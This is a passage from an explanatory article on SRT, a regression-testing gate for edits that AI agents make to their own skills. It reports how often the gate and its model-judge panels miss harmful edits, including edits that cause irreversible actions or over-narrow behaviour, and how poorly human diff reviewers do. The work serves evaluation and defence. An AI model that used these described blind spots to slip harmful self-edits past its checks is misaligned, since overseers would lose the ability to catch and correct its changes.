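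| Every 10 rounds | 0.83 | 17 | 8.0 | 12.9 |
| Every 50 rounds | 0.86 | 14 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| After every update | 0.89 | 11 | 6.9 | 23.5 |

The limit is very weak. At the default coverage of 0.86, one edit could lower the average score on a skill's old tasks by 14 points without exceeding it. After eight edits, the separate limits add up to 112 points, which is more than the agent could lose.

Rewriting the tests every 10 rounds gave lower coverage and took less time than rewriting them every 50. One would expect the reverse, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

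The measured coverage also doesn't meet the definition in the proof. Yi and colleagues count an old task as covered if it belongs to the same group of behaviours as a test input, which doesn't guarantee that its reward is safe. After an accepted edit, 4.0% of the covered tasks lost reward, compared with 18% of the uncovered ones. Because 86% of old tasks were covered, they still accounted for more than half of the loss:

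(0.86 × 4.0) / (0.86 × 4.0 + 0.14 × 18) ≈ 0.58

If the proof's assumption held, this share would be zero. Yi and colleagues also give a version of the limit that allows for errors, 1 − Cov + ε Cov, where ε is the probability that a covered task gets worse anyway. They measured an error rate of 7% for tests that rely on model judges, which raises the limit at the default coverage from 14 to 20 points. They describe the limit as an accounting rule, not a safety guarantee. Developers can still use coverage to see which old tasks need more tests.

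### Errors that the tests miss

When a program can't check an answer, SRT takes the majority vote of five model judges from three model families. In the audit, this panel missed 11% of harmful edits, while a single GPT-5.1 judge missed 16%. But models often make the same mistakes, so five votes provide less information than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The choice of test writer matters for a similar reason. For each of the five models that Yi and colleagues tried as the agent, SRT did worst when the same model also wrote the tests.

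Separate tests for each skill can also miss conflicts between skills. Yi and colleagues studied 180 cases in which two skills used the same helper code and both changed in one round. With separate tests, both skills still worked in 71% of cases. Adding a joint test of the shared code raised that share to 82%. The joint test caught 71% of the conflicts that the separate tests missed, but similar joint tests caught only 52% when five skills changed together.

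*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a more extreme case with skills trained into a model's weights. Of 72 trained versions of simple digit skills, 70 would have passed when tested alone, yet every ordered pair interfered when the model had to use both in one call. Written skills may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test them in the combinations users need.

SRT has no tests to run when a skill has no history. New skills made up 18% of the proposals, and SRT accepted them all without tests until the next scheduled rewrite. The tests for a well-used skill may also have gaps. In one case, an edit restricted a skill to a single customer, and SRT accepted it because none of the eight tests involved another customer. Using 12 tests instead of eight reduced the share of over-narrow edits that SRT missed from 14% to 9%.

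Other failures don't show up when each test starts from a clean environment. SRT missed 34% of harmful edits that left something behind between calls, and 47% of those that caused an irreversible action, such as sending data before checking it. It also can't write a refusal test from past runs if the agent has never received a malicious request. An agent still needs separate safety tests, and a gradual rollout may reveal some of the remaining problems.

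### Correct changes that the tests block

Tests based on past behaviour can also preserve past mistakes. To measure this, Yi and colleagues recorded wrong outputs from 60 skills as the expected test results, then proposed the right fix for each. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes. SRT reduces this by retiring an outcome test when the edited skill gives the known correct answer but fails the test. With this rule, SRT blocked 8% of the fixes. The rule works only for tasks with a reliable answer key.

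In the software study, Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83 to 91% of the tests that passed only because of a fault still did so after several later changes to the project. Each of these tests would fail when someone fixed the fault, and the developer would have to work out whether the fix or the test was wrong.

A test can also become outdated when the data changes. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes tests that look up the expected values in the live system each time they run. One such test checks that the agent read a database before allocating anything, which still makes sense to require when the records change.

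Chance can block a good edit too. Suppose that a skill has a 4% chance of failing each of its eight tests on any run. Even with no edit, the probability that at least one test fails is

1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 0.28

SRT would then prompt the proposer to repair a fault that doesn't exist. Repair attempts give both good and harmful edits another chance to pass. Running each test several times would reduce the risk of rejecting a good edit or accepting a harmful one, but it would take more compute.

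When a test and an edit conflict, a person may have to decide which to trust. Yi and colleagues had 18 software-engineering students judge whether edits were safe. When the students saw only the changes to the text, they were right 54.8% of the time, little better than guessing, since about half the edits were harmful. This suggests that approval gates that rely on a person reading a diff, like the optional one in Hermes Agent, may be unreliable. When the students also saw SRT's tests and results, they were right 84.6% of the time, and their median decision time fell from 95 to 61 seconds. But the tests usually pointed to the right decision, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers would notice a test that enforces an old mistake.
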